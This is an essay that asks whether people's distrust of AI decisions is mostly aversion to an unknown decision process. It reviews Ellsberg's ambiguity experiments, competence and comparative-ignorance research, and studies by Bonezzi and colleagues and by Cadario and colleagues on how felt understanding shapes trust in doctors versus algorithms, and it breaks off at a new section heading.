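# Is distrust of AI decisions mostly aversion to an unknown decision process?

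## Algorithm aversion, ambiguity aversion and the claim that links them

People sometimes refuse advice or a decision from a computer that they would accept from a person, and some refuse it even when they know the computer is right more often. Psychologists and economists call this algorithm aversion and disagree about its cause. One possible explanation, drawn from older economic research on bets with unknown odds, is that people avoid the computer because they do not know how it reaches its decisions.

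Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) report a simple case of the behaviour in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. In their experiment at a German university, 143 students played a businessperson who had to choose either a specialised algorithm or human experts to carry out a service. Depending on the group, the service was driving passengers, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matching people for dates, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. The algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%, and a student received €4 for a success. Students didn't have to take these odds on trust, because the outcome was decided by drawing from a pack of ten cards, of which seven won if the student had chosen the algorithm and six if the student had chosen the experts. Choosing the algorithm was therefore worth €2.80 on average,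 and choosing the experts €2.40. Still, 56 students (39%) chose the experts. The share was 49% in the three scenarios with grave possible consequences and 29% in the other three.

Forty cents is a small price, and no group chose between two human teams at 70% and 60%, so some of the 56 may have taken the worse pack for reasons unrelated to machines. But the choices differed between scenarios even though the cards were the same, so the story around the cards made a difference.

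Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm or AI system than on a human source that is equally or less accurate. Definitions vary, and Filiz and colleagues collected two dozen of them. Some authors, citing forecasting experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, apply the term only to people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes. Others use it for any general dislike of algorithms. Filiz and colleagues reserve it for people who know that the algorithm is better but still reject it, while Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, includes any unwillingness to accept an algorithm's advice or decisions. The condition on accuracy is worth keeping because it is reasonable to avoid a bad algorithm. People can also show the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which they rely more on the same advice when told that it comes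 from an algorithm. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that researchers now dispute whether reluctance is the default.

Experimenters measure reliance by letting people choose a source, as the German students did, or by asking what they would do in an imagined case. They can also record the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). Someone who guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Answers about imagined cases have no consequences for the respondent, and Filiz and colleagues cite two earlier studies of that kind that reached different conclusions about whether aversion increases when a decision has more serious consequences.

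### Ellsberg's urns

The explanation from unknown odds goes back to a thought experiment in Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. There are two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I holds an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour and nothing otherwise.

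Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather draw from Urn II, whether they are betting on red or on black. Ellsberg based this on informally questioning colleagues and others. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews five decades of experiments in which students, business owners, actuaries and executives showed the same overall tendency.

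Each choice looks reasonable alone, but no single probability is consistent with both. Let *p* be the probability that a person assigns to drawing red from Urn I, so that black has probability 1 − *p*. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red implies that *p* is below 0.5, but preferring it for the bet on black implies that 1 − *p* is below 0.5, and so that *p* is above 0.5. A person who suspects that Urn I is short of red balls, and puts *p* at 0.4, should be glad to bet on black from that urn, with a 0.6 chance of winning. Caution about money does not explain the choices either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and the person's feelings about those amounts apply equally to all the bets.

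Ellsberg found that many people stood by their choices after he showed them that those choices violated the axioms of rational choice proposed by the statistician L. J. Savage. Savage himself still stood by his when Ellsberg last asked him.

Economists describe the difference between the urns as one between risk, where a person knows the probabilities, and ambiguity, where the person does not. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over one with unknown odds when there is no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Someone who believes that the experimenter has rigged Urn I has such a reason. That person is a pessimist about the urn, and a pessimist's choices fit a probability. Ambiguity-averse people have no such belief. In Ellsberg's description, many people do not expect the worst but act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate.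 For example, a person can sincerely put the chance of red at 50% and bet as though it were 45%. Ambiguity aversion is this gap between estimate and action, so evidence of it in people's dealings with AI would have to show the same gap.

Evidence about the urn weakens the effect but does not remove it. Ellsberg considered a reader who has drawn four balls from Urn I, two red and two black. People in that position are less reluctant to bet on Urn I, but they will still pay much less to draw from it than from Urn II. Ellsberg defined ambiguity as a matter of the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information", so a person may have plenty of figures and still face high ambiguity if the figures conflict or if it is unclear whether they apply to the case at hand.

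People who do not know the odds also respond too little to differences in likelihood, as if everything were closer to fifty-fifty. This separate error, called a-insensitivity (the *a* stands for ambiguity), involves no dislike. Baillon and colleagues (2012) treat it as a failure of understanding that comes before any liking or disliking.

*The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) measured both effects in almost 2,200 Dutch adults, who chose between bets on the Amsterdam stock index and lotteries with known odds. On average, they valued a bet that €1,000 in the index would grow to more than €1,100 in six months the same as a known 36% chance of the same prize. They also valued a bet that it would fall below €950 at 36%. A bet that pays in either event should then be worth 72%, but they valued it at 42%, which shows strong a-insensitivity.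 Ambiguity aversion shows up when the values of a bet and its opposite are added. Participants valued the bet on more than €1,100 at 36% and the bet against it at 52%. One of the two must win, so the values should sum to 100%, but they sum to 88%.

### When people seek ambiguity

Ellsberg did not think he had found a general dislike of the unknown. Machina and Siniscalchi describe an example from his doctoral thesis in which the balls come in ten colours and only one colour wins. One urn has ten balls of each colour, so the chance of winning is 10%. The other has the colours in unknown amounts. Ellsberg expected a good number of people to choose the unknown urn here, because its chance of winning cannot be much lower than 10% and could be far higher.

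Later experiments support him. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the experimental work, and *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018) summarises the resulting pattern. People tend to avoid ambiguity when they have a moderate or high chance of winning something, and when they face an unlikely loss. They tend to seek it when a win is unlikely, and for most other losses.

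In *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested all four situations under one design. They had 501 participants across these situations and some mixed bets. Each person chose between an option with known odds and a matching one with unknown odds.

| Bet | Usual finding in earlier experiments | Share taking the unknown odds | Same share, leaving out people close to neutral |
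|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance to win €20 | avoid ambiguity | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance to win €20 | seek ambiguity | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance to lose €20 | seek ambiguity | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance to lose €20 | avoid ambiguity | 63% | 28% |

In the full sample, only the even chance of winning produced any aversion. The effect fell slightly short of conventional significance in these plain choices (p = 0.076), but a finer measurement on the same people confirmed it. The result for the unlikely loss was the opposite of the usual pattern. The pattern returned in all four rows once Kocher and colleagues excluded people who were close to indifferent, but those people made up 63% to 78% of each group, so the last column rests on 17 to 26 participants per row. The 2018 journal version has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, which is about as much as the results support. The Dutch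 data also support that title. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted their respondents into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample: close to neutral, averse, mildly seeking, and too erratic to classify.

There is also some doubt about what the urn experiments measure. In most of them, somebody else knows what is in the ambiguous urn. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed that feature while keeping the odds unknown, and his subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. If this finding holds up, much of the classical result is wariness of being the less informed party. The result would still be relevant to AI, because a patient or loan applicant usually knows less about the system than the company that built it.

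An AI system that is right 70% or 90% of the time, used by someone who gains when it is right, belongs in the top row of the table, where people tend to avoid ambiguity. A system that proposes long shots, such as drug candidates with a one in ten chance of working, belongs in the second row. If people are reacting to ambiguity, an unknown decision process should deter them from using the first system and attract some of them to the second.

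### Not knowing the hit rate and not knowing the method

Someone faced with an AI system may not know how often it is right (accuracy ambiguity) or how it reaches its decisions (process ambiguity), and one can be high while the other is low. Suppose a hospital has run a system on 10,000 old scans for which surgeons later established the right diagnosis, and the system got 9,200 of them right. The staff now know its accuracy, 92%, quite precisely, but the test hasn't reduced process ambiguity. They still can't say which features of a scan lead to its answer, and perhaps nobody at the manufacturer can either. With a one-page checklist for a disease that doctors first described last month, users can see the whole method, but nobody knows yet how well it works.

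The only ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns is about the odds. Nobody can trace how a hand ends up on one ball rather than another, yet people willingly bet on Urn II because they know the chance is 50%. On the classical theory, an AI's known hit rate of 92% should likewise leave no ambiguity to dislike, however the AI reaches its decisions. So anyone who attributes distrust of AI to its unknown process has to explain why the process matters to people who already know the odds.

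The most natural answer is that 92% is an average. The system might be right on 95% of common cases, which make up nine in ten, and on 65% of rare ones, which gives 92% overall. A patient does not know whether their own scan is a common or a rare case, though someone who understood the method might be able to tell. A second worry is that the figure comes from old scans, and an unknown method may fail without warning when the hospital buys a new scanner. Both worries fit Ellsberg's definition well, because they are doubts about whether the information applies. But they are still doubts about odds, and an up-to-date table of accuracy for each type of case would settle most of them without explaining how the system works. If process ambiguity consists only of such doubts, it is a more detailed form of accuracy ambiguity.

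Another answer draws on a 2007 experiment by Halevy, which Machina and Siniscalchi report. Halevy added two urns to Ellsberg's pair. In one, the experimenter had drawn the number of black balls at random, with every number equally likely. The other was all red or all black, with even chances. Both urns give a 50% chance of winning once the stages are combined. The people who treated them as plain 50% bets were typically the ones who did not mind Ellsberg's ambiguous urn. So ambiguity-averse people seem to have trouble with odds that come in stages, even when every stage is known, and they might have the same trouble with an AI's hit rate that results from thousands of hidden steps. The experiment supports the idea that telling people the overall odds does not always reassure them. It gives weaker support to the idea that people dislike an unknown process, because Halevy's subjects knew exactly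 how the experimenter had filled the urns.

Alternatively, people may simply dislike not knowing how a decision was made, whatever the odds. But this dislike is broader than the ambiguity aversion Ellsberg described, so the urn experiments support it by little more than analogy.

In the German card game, a student who chose the algorithm had seven winning cards out of ten, with no rare cases, new scanner or hidden layers to make the odds uncertain. Unknown odds, at any level of detail, therefore cannot explain why 39% preferred the pack with six winning cards. A defender of the ambiguity explanation could reply that no algorithm was running either, and that the students were following a habit formed with real systems whose odds they did not know. This is possible, but the experiment offers no way to check it.

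### What "mostly" means

The ambiguity account is the claim that distrust of AI decisions is mostly ambiguity aversion about how those decisions are made. On this account, people feel they know less about how an AI system decides than about how a person does, this makes them rely on the system less than their own estimate of its accuracy would warrant, and this shortfall makes up most of the difference between their reliance on humans and on machines.

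The last part needs a number. Call it the share explained: the fraction of the gap between reliance on humans and on AI that disappears when process ambiguity is removed and accuracy, real and believed, is held fixed. As a formula,

share explained = (gap before − gap after) ÷ gap before.

In an invented example, 70% of people follow a piece of medical advice when it comes from a doctor, and 50% follow the same advice when it comes from an AI system, a gap of 20 points. When experimenters remove the process ambiguity and change nothing else, 65% follow the system. The gap falls to 5 points, so the share explained by ambiguity is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. "Mostly" means more than half, so on these figures the ambiguity account would be right.

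Holding believed accuracy fixed is the hard part. Suppose the explanation that removed the ambiguity also persuaded people that the system is right 85% of the time, when they had thought 75%. Some of the new reliance would then be an ordinary response to higher expected accuracy. If that accounts for half of the 15 points, the share explained by ambiguity drops to 37.5% and the ambiguity account fails, even though the total increase in reliance is the same. If an experiment reports only that explanations raised trust, we can't tell whether they did so by reducing ambiguity or by raising believed accuracy.

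The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. A gap that falls from 4 points to 1 gives 75% too, but with 200 people in each group, the standard error of such a gap is about 5 points. Where people rely on the machine at least as much as on the human, there is no gap to explain.

Laboratory bets give a rough idea of how much of the distrust ambiguity aversion could explain. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the median participant valued the ambiguous version of an even bet like a known 48% chance of winning, giving up two percentage points to avoid the ambiguity. Among participants who were not close to neutral, the median was 43%, a loss of seven points. The German students who chose the human experts gave up ten. People may dislike an obscure AI system more than an urn with unknown contents, but showing that would take separate evidence.

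### What the ambiguity account predicts

If this account is right, people should distrust an AI system more when they feel they don't understand how it decides. Few patients could explain how a radiologist reads a scan, but to trust the radiologist they need only feel that they could. Among people who give the same estimate of a system's accuracy, those who feel they understand it should rely on it more. The preference for a human expert should disappear when the expert seems just as hard to understand. It would be evidence against the account if someone fully understood a simple scoring formula, accepted that it outperforms the expert, and still preferred the expert.

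If distrust of AI is mostly aversion to an unknown decision process, people who avoid ambiguous bets should also be the ones who avoid AI. This is a fair test because ambiguity attitudes seem to be personal traits. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion was largely stable over two and a half years and carried over from bets on the stock market to bets on the climate, and that the averse group held the fewest risky investments. A-insensitivity carried over less well. A weak correlation would not refute the account, however, because the review by Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed results when researchers compared laboratory attitudes with behaviour elsewhere. It also matters which ambiguity a study measures. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, for instance, measures accuracy ambiguity, since the uncertain event is whether a forecaster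 will turn out to be right.

A-insensitivity also complicates the test. Someone might treat an AI system's 90% accuracy as if it were 75%, because the odds feel vague, and a familiar doctor's 80% as if it were 78%. This person would pick the doctor without disliking ambiguity. Poor odds can separate a-insensitivity from ambiguity aversion. Someone who is merely insensitive will overrate an obscure system that is right 10% of the time, whereas someone who dislikes ambiguity but judges likelihoods well will still underrate it.

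Finally, distrust should shrink when people are told how a system decides, as opposed to how often it is right. The cleanest experiment would tell everyone how often the system is right, explain its method to half of them, and then check that both halves still believe the same accuracy rate. The account concerns how ignorant people feel, so an empty explanation that makes them feel informed should raise their reliance as much as a true one.

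## The case that people avoid AI because its process is unknown

Ellsberg's theory doesn't explain why people who know how often a system is right should still care how it works. Psychologists who built on his urn experiments in the 1980s and 1990s offered an explanation when they argued that the discomfort comes from people feeling ignorant about what they are betting on, rather than from the odds.

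### Feeling ignorant

Frisch and Baron (1988) defined ambiguity as "the subjective experience of missing information relevant to a prediction". Ellsberg's Urn I produces this experience because the bettor doesn't know how many red balls it holds, and knowing would help them bet. Urn II doesn't produce it because the bettor already knows how many red balls it holds, even though the next ball is still hard to predict. An AI system resembles Urn I because its users don't know how it reaches its answers.

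Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested a broader idea, the competence hypothesis, which holds that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject they feel they know about. How competent they feel depends on what they know relative to what anyone could know. In one experiment, Heath and Tversky recruited 23 students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about politics and ignorant about football, or the reverse. The students predicted the results of 20 football games and 20 state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and estimated how likely each prediction was to come true. Later they ranked sets of three bets that, by their own estimates, were equally likely to win: a prediction on the subject they knew, a prediction on the subject they didn't know, and a draw from a box of numbered chips. They preferred bets on the familiar subject,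 with an average rank of 1.64, to the chips (2.12) and the unfamiliar subject (2.23).

This preference made the students win less often. Their predictions on their familiar subject came true 60% of the time, while the chips would have won 69% of the time. Algorithm aversion is similar, since people choose the option they feel they understand and are right less often as a result. The comparison is imperfect because these students were overconfident and did not know they were lowering their chance of winning, whereas the German students in the card game could count the winning cards.

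Overconfidence cannot explain another of Heath and Tversky's results. They asked 68 students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true, for example that the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles. Other students priced bets on the opposite statement. One of the two must be true, so the two bets should be worth $7.50 on average, however little people know. Students paid an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar matters and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. These prices are equivalent to a 47.5% and a 39.7% chance of winning $15. The difference of nearly eight percentage points is larger than people usually give up to avoid Ellsberg's urn, and close to the ten points that some of the German students gave up to avoid the algorithm.

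Heath and Tversky attribute the preference to credit and blame. People who bet on a subject they know can take credit for a win and treat a loss as an upset, while people who bet in ignorance get little credit for a win and look foolish if they lose. The same reasoning extends to AI. A manager who followed an analyst's reasoning can defend a decision that went wrong by explaining that reasoning, but a manager who followed an opaque system has no reasoning to give.

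Heath and Tversky presented their results as evidence against ambiguity aversion, which is a problem for the ambiguity account. A student's hunch about a football game has much vaguer odds than a box of numbered chips, so someone who dislikes unknown odds should bet on the chips. Students who felt competent bet on their hunch instead. If lacking that feeling also explains distrust of AI, then "ambiguity aversion" is a loose name for the cause. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) partly support the account. Earlier tests had mixed up how ambiguous a bet was with how much control the bettor had over it. Three experiments that separated the two found that ambiguity aversion and competence each had an effect. A defender can therefore say that people are put off both by unclear odds and by not understanding. The account is strongest in this wider form, but its supporters cannot then count every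 urn experiment as evidence for it.

### Comparison and knowability

Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, argued that people feel ignorant mainly when something, such as a clearer bet or a better-informed person, reminds them of what they don't know. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, describe the main experiment. Stanford students priced a ticket that paid $100 if a poker chip of a certain colour came out of a bag. One bag had known odds and the other had unknown odds, as with Ellsberg's urns. Students who priced both tickets offered an average of $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. When separate groups priced one ticket each, the aversion disappeared, with averages of $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

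If this is right, AI systems are at a disadvantage when people compare them with a familiar alternative. Almost everyone who hears about a medical AI has been to a doctor, so they think of doctors at once. They might accept the AI if they considered it on its own, but it seems obscure compared with a doctor.

Other researchers found that some of the aversion remains even when people do not compare the bets. In a series of experiments, *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (Chow and Sarin, 2001) confirmed that the difference in price is larger when people compare the bets, but it did not disappear when they saw no comparison. Arlo-Costa and Helzner gave 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University a similar task with a $55 prize. The students offered $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one, although each student priced only one bag at that stage. On balance, comparison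 seems to increase the aversion without being necessary for it. This fits the ambiguity account, which has to explain why people also distrust an AI system when nobody has offered them a human alternative.

People are also more reluctant to bet when the missing fact seems knowable. Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to bet either on whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall the next day, or on whether it had risen or fallen the day before, which they couldn't look up. The odds were equally unclear, but 67% preferred to bet on the next day. Similarly, Chow and Sarin found that people will pay more to bet on which of two apples has more seeds if nobody has cut the apples open than if somebody has already counted the seeds (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021, *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*).

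Fox and colleagues conclude that people dislike betting on something they don't know only to the extent that they think it could be known, and that they mind pure chance much less. They tested this with an urn of three balls, each either red or black, in unknown proportions. People could bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn or on the colour of the majority. If red and black seem equally likely, both bets have a 50% chance of winning. But the majority colour is already fixed and somebody could look it up, while the draw depends partly on chance. People who disliked Ellsberg's unknown urn preferred the draw. The less people felt they knew, the more they wanted an element of chance, and some chose a bet that was worse by any standard to get it.

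Engineers built and tested a commercial AI system, so its workings seem to be known to others but not to the user. Nobody can look up the contents of a doctor's mind. If uncertainty bothers people more when others have the missing information, the ambiguity account could explain why they treat a machine differently from a doctor. It also predicts, oddly, that people should be less bothered by a system that its own makers cannot explain than by one whose makers keep its workings secret.

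### A model of the overseer's choice

Economists have turned dislike of ambiguity into formulas, and a simple one shows how it could lead an overseer (a person who can accept or override an AI system's output) to make worse decisions. Suppose that testing has established only that a system is right between 65% and 95% of the time, the range that participants will read in a trial Nguyen (2026) registered under the title *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*. In the alpha-maxmin model, the value of following the system is a weighted average of the two ends of the range:

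value of following = α × worst accuracy + (1 − α) × best accuracy.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on the worst case. Someone with α = 0.5 values the system at the middle of the range, 80%, and is neutral towards ambiguity. Someone with α = 0.7 values it at 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 95%, which is 74%. Someone with α below 0.5 finds the uncertainty attractive.

Suppose now that an overseer is right 77% of the time without help. With this range, the value of following the system is 95 − 30α, which is less than 77 when α is above 0.6. The overseer with α = 0.7 therefore overrides the system, while the neutral overseer follows it. If the true accuracy is in the middle of the range, at 80%, overriding results in three fewer correct decisions in every hundred. Knowing that the accuracy is exactly 80% would prevent this loss, because the overseer would have no worst or best case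 to weigh and would follow the system whatever their α. A narrower range of 75% to 85% would also help, because the overseer would then override the system only if their α were above 0.8.

The calculation assumes that overseers know their own accuracy exactly, which is rarely true. Suppose this overseer's accuracy could be anywhere from 67% to 87%, with 77% still in the middle. At α = 0.7, the overseer treats their own judgement as 73% accurate and the system as 74% accurate, and so follows the system. A dislike of ambiguity therefore favours whichever source seems less ambiguous, human or AI, and it explains why people avoid AI only if they regard human judgement as the clearer of the two.

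The model so far describes accuracy ambiguity, since nothing in the formula represents how the system works. It could include the process by letting ignorance of it widen the range, because people who don't know the method can't tell how far an average of 80% applies to their own case. In this version, the process still matters only because knowing it helps people estimate the odds.

The other way is to subtract a separate penalty for not understanding. If the penalty is four percentage points, a system with a known accuracy of exactly 80% counts as only 76% accurate to the overseer, who will override it. An explanation could remove this penalty, but no accuracy figure would. Heath and Tversky's results favour this version, because their students preferred to bet on familiar subjects even when the chance of winning seemed equal. Fox and colleagues express a similar idea in their source models,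 in which people give less weight to the same probability when they feel ignorant about where the uncertainty comes from.

### The objection that human minds are opaque too

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without the owner's consent and was sentenced to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him as highly likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was proprietary and so he couldn't find out how it had produced the rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) discuss the case in *The Human Black-Box* and point out that judges, recruiters and physicians also assess people every day without explaining how they do it. If an unknown process puts people off AI, it should put them off these human decision-makers too.

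People expect machines to explain their decisions more fully than humans do. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, in which respondents rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they demanded more explanation from an algorithm than from a judge (5.79 vs. 5.17), from a hiring algorithm than from a recruiter (5.66 vs. 4.73), and from a diagnostic algorithm than from a radiologist (5.77 vs. 5.43).

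Bonezzi and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Psychologists already knew that people overestimate how well they understand mechanical devices, and that they tend to become much less confident when they have to explain one step by step. Bonezzi and colleagues applied this test to decisions in three experiments, each with about 400 online respondents. Each respondent read about a decision made by either a human or an algorithm, and rated how well they understood the process from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave the rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

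| Decision | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Is a job applicant suitable, judging by a video interview? | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Does an MRI scan show disease? | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain how the judge decides lowered respondents' ratings of their own understanding by 2.13 points, compared with 0.93 for the algorithm, so the gap between the two shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The invitation to write "GAP" may have lowered the ratings, but everyone who had to explain received it. Recruiters were a partial exception, because respondents still felt they understood them better than the algorithm by 0.80 points after explaining. That may be partly justified, since many people have had job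 interviews.

Bonezzi and colleagues argue that the illusion comes from projection, in which people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some of 400 respondents that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the others that ordinary people are very bad at it. Neither message contained any information about judges or algorithms. Respondents who read the encouraging message rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for those who read the discouraging one. Ratings for an algorithm hardly differed between the two groups (3.96 and 3.99). Respondents' ratings of their own understanding also correlated more strongly with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than with their ratings of the algorithm (0.48).

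In another experiment, some respondents first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. They rated their understanding of how radiologists read scans at 3.25, compared with 4.17 among those who had not done this writing. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect, presumably because people had never thought they resembled one.

Given these results, the objection supports the ambiguity account, as long as the account is about how little people feel they know. In the model's terms, people assign a narrow range to the doctor and a wide one to the machine, although they know little about either. An experimenter could therefore reduce the preference for humans by making people realise how little they understand humans, without saying anything about AI.

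### How much of the distrust this explains

Bonezzi and colleagues came close to testing this in their fourth experiment. They asked 300 people to imagine they had applied for a job and failed a screening based on a video interview. One group read that a recruiter had judged the video, and another read that an algorithm had. A third group also read that a recruiter had judged it, but first wrote about how different they were from recruiters.

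| Who judged the video | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Trust in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after writing about differences | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

The writing task removed about two thirds of the gap in understanding between the recruiter and the algorithm, and 36% of the gap in trust, which fell from 1.17 points to 0.75. If trust in the recruiter had kept falling at the same rate until the recruiter seemed as hard to understand as the algorithm, the task would have removed 53% of the trust gap. That estimate is generous, because dwelling on how different recruiters are could also lower trust in other ways, such as by making them seem less sympathetic.

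Bonezzi and colleagues also estimated how much of the distrust was associated with differences in understanding. Each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.29 points more trust, and respondents understood the recruiter 1.52 points better than the AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.44 points, or 37% of the total trust gap of 1.18. This figure would be too high if respondents who trusted recruiters for some unrelated reason told themselves that they understood recruiters.

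Either way, most of the gap remained in this experiment. The statistical estimate leaves 0.74 points unexplained by felt understanding. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) names concerns about autonomy, distrust of institutions and opacity as reasons people underuse helpful AI. Either of the first two could explain part of the remainder. The experiment also measured trust among people who imagined failing a screening, and people who have just failed one may care more than others about who rejected them.

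People's sense that they understand how humans decide can also make them trust humans less. Bonezzi and colleagues note that people who know they tend to favour their own sex or ethnic group may expect a recruiter to do the same, and may then trust the algorithm more. This is consistent with the ambiguity account, because such people have learned something unfavourable about the recruiter's accuracy or fairness. But it means that a familiar process reassures people only when they approve of how they imagine it works.

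### A one-page explanation

If the account is right, people should also accept an AI system more readily once they feel they understand it. Lowering their confidence that they understand humans does not test this. The strongest evidence for it comes from *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021), which reports five experiments with 2,699 participants in total, followed by a test with real advertisements.

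They first confirmed that the illusion exists in medicine. Participants read that either a doctor or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, rated how well they understood how this was done, explained it, and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. The drop for the doctor was much smaller than the one Bonezzi and colleagues found for radiologists, and participants still rated their understanding of the doctor clearly higher. Two more experiments linked this difference to the illusion, finding that participants believed they understood doctors better than algorithms because they overestimated how well they understood doctors.

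In the two experiments that matter most for the ambiguity account, some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm makes a diagnosis, and others saw none. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), one version of the diagram used a checklist of four features of a mole (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). Another showed a machine-learning system comparing the user's photograph with a library of moles known to be benign or cancerous, then classifying the mole as low-risk or high-risk. All participants rated their understanding and then said how likely they would be to use a service that relied on a doctor or an algorithm to find skin cancer.

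| | Understanding: doctor | Understanding: algorithm | Intended use: doctor | Intended use: algorithm | Gap in intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment, no diagram | 5.31 | 4.20 | 5.18 | 4.61 | 0.57 |
| Same experiment, with diagram | 5.79 | 5.71 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 0.01 |
| Other experiment, no diagram | 5.20 | 4.50 | 5.73 | 4.66 | 1.08 |
| Same experiment, with diagram | 6.15 | 5.92 | 6.07 | 5.49 | 0.58 |

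In the experiment at the top of the table, a single diagram all but eliminated the preference for the doctor. It did so by making the algorithm more attractive, while the doctor lost nothing. Treating the diagram as if it had removed the process ambiguity and changed nothing else, the share explained is

(0.57 − 0.01) ÷ 0.57 = 98%.

On this evidence alone, the ambiguity account would be right by a wide margin. But in the other experiment, shown in the lower half of the table, the diagram closed (1.08 − 0.58) ÷ 1.08, or 46%, of the gap, which is just short of "mostly". Adding the two experiments' gaps together gives 64%. A defender could add that the diagram did less in the other experiment because it left more ambiguity. Participants there still felt that they understood the doctor better by 0.22 points, down from 0.70. If intended use had kept rising in step with understanding, closing that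 remaining difference would have brought the share to about two thirds.

Each participant rated only a doctor or only an algorithm. If aversion vanishes when people judge each option alone, as the strict version of comparative ignorance holds, there should have been little or no gap to begin with. Perhaps participants who read about the algorithm thought of their doctor without prompting. Fox and Tversky allowed for such spontaneous comparisons in their own experiments, but this makes their hypothesis hard to refute.

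The diagrams also gave little detail. Someone who has seen that an algorithm compares a mole with other moles still doesn't know how it measures similarity or which features count most. This is consistent with the ambiguity account, because even a sketch can make people feel informed. But the checklist also told participants that the algorithm examines the same four features as a doctor, and that likeness may have reassured them more than knowing how the algorithm works.

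### Why the share may be too high

The 98% figure comes from stated intentions. Nobody in these experiments had a mole examined, paid for a service or lost anything by answering carelessly. Participants also rated how well they understood the provider just before saying whether they would use it. People like to appear consistent, so someone who has just admitted to not understanding an algorithm may feel they should be reluctant to use it. This would widen the gap in the group that saw no diagram and so exaggerate the diagram's benefit. Both problems would be smaller if participants made choices with money at stake.

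Cadario and colleagues came closer to measuring real behaviour by running Google advertisements for SkinVision, an app that checks moles for signs of cancer. Over five days, Google displayed two versions of the advertisement 14,013 times in total. The plain version said that an algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The explanatory version added that the algorithm does this by comparing their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the plain version 3.29% of the time and on the explanatory version 6.36% of the time.

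It is impressive that a few extra words nearly doubled the response, and these people were doing their own searches. But a click is free and only opens the app's page in a store. The test included no advertisement for a doctor, so it can't show what share of the gap between human and machine the extra words closed. A more specific advertisement may also attract more clicks for any product. To tie the effect to algorithms, Cadario and colleagues would have needed two more advertisements for a dermatologist, one with a description of the method and one without.

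The more serious problem is that the diagrams may also have made participants think the algorithm was more accurate. A library of moles with known diagnoses seems like a good basis for a diagnosis, and a checklist of sensible features seems medically sound. Participants who had imagined something cruder would have had good reason to expect fewer mistakes after seeing either diagram. If that expectation made them more willing to use the algorithm, the increase does not count towards the share of distrust explained by aversion to an unknown process. The advertisement has the same problem, since an app that compares shape, size and colour sounds more competent than one that merely "checks".

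The conclusion depends on how much of the narrowing came from people believing the AI was more accurate. If that belief produced half of the narrowing in the more favourable experiment, the share explained by the unknown process would fall from 98% to 49%. In the other experiment, the same correction would reduce it to 23%.

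## The case that distrust comes from how people judge errors and accuracy

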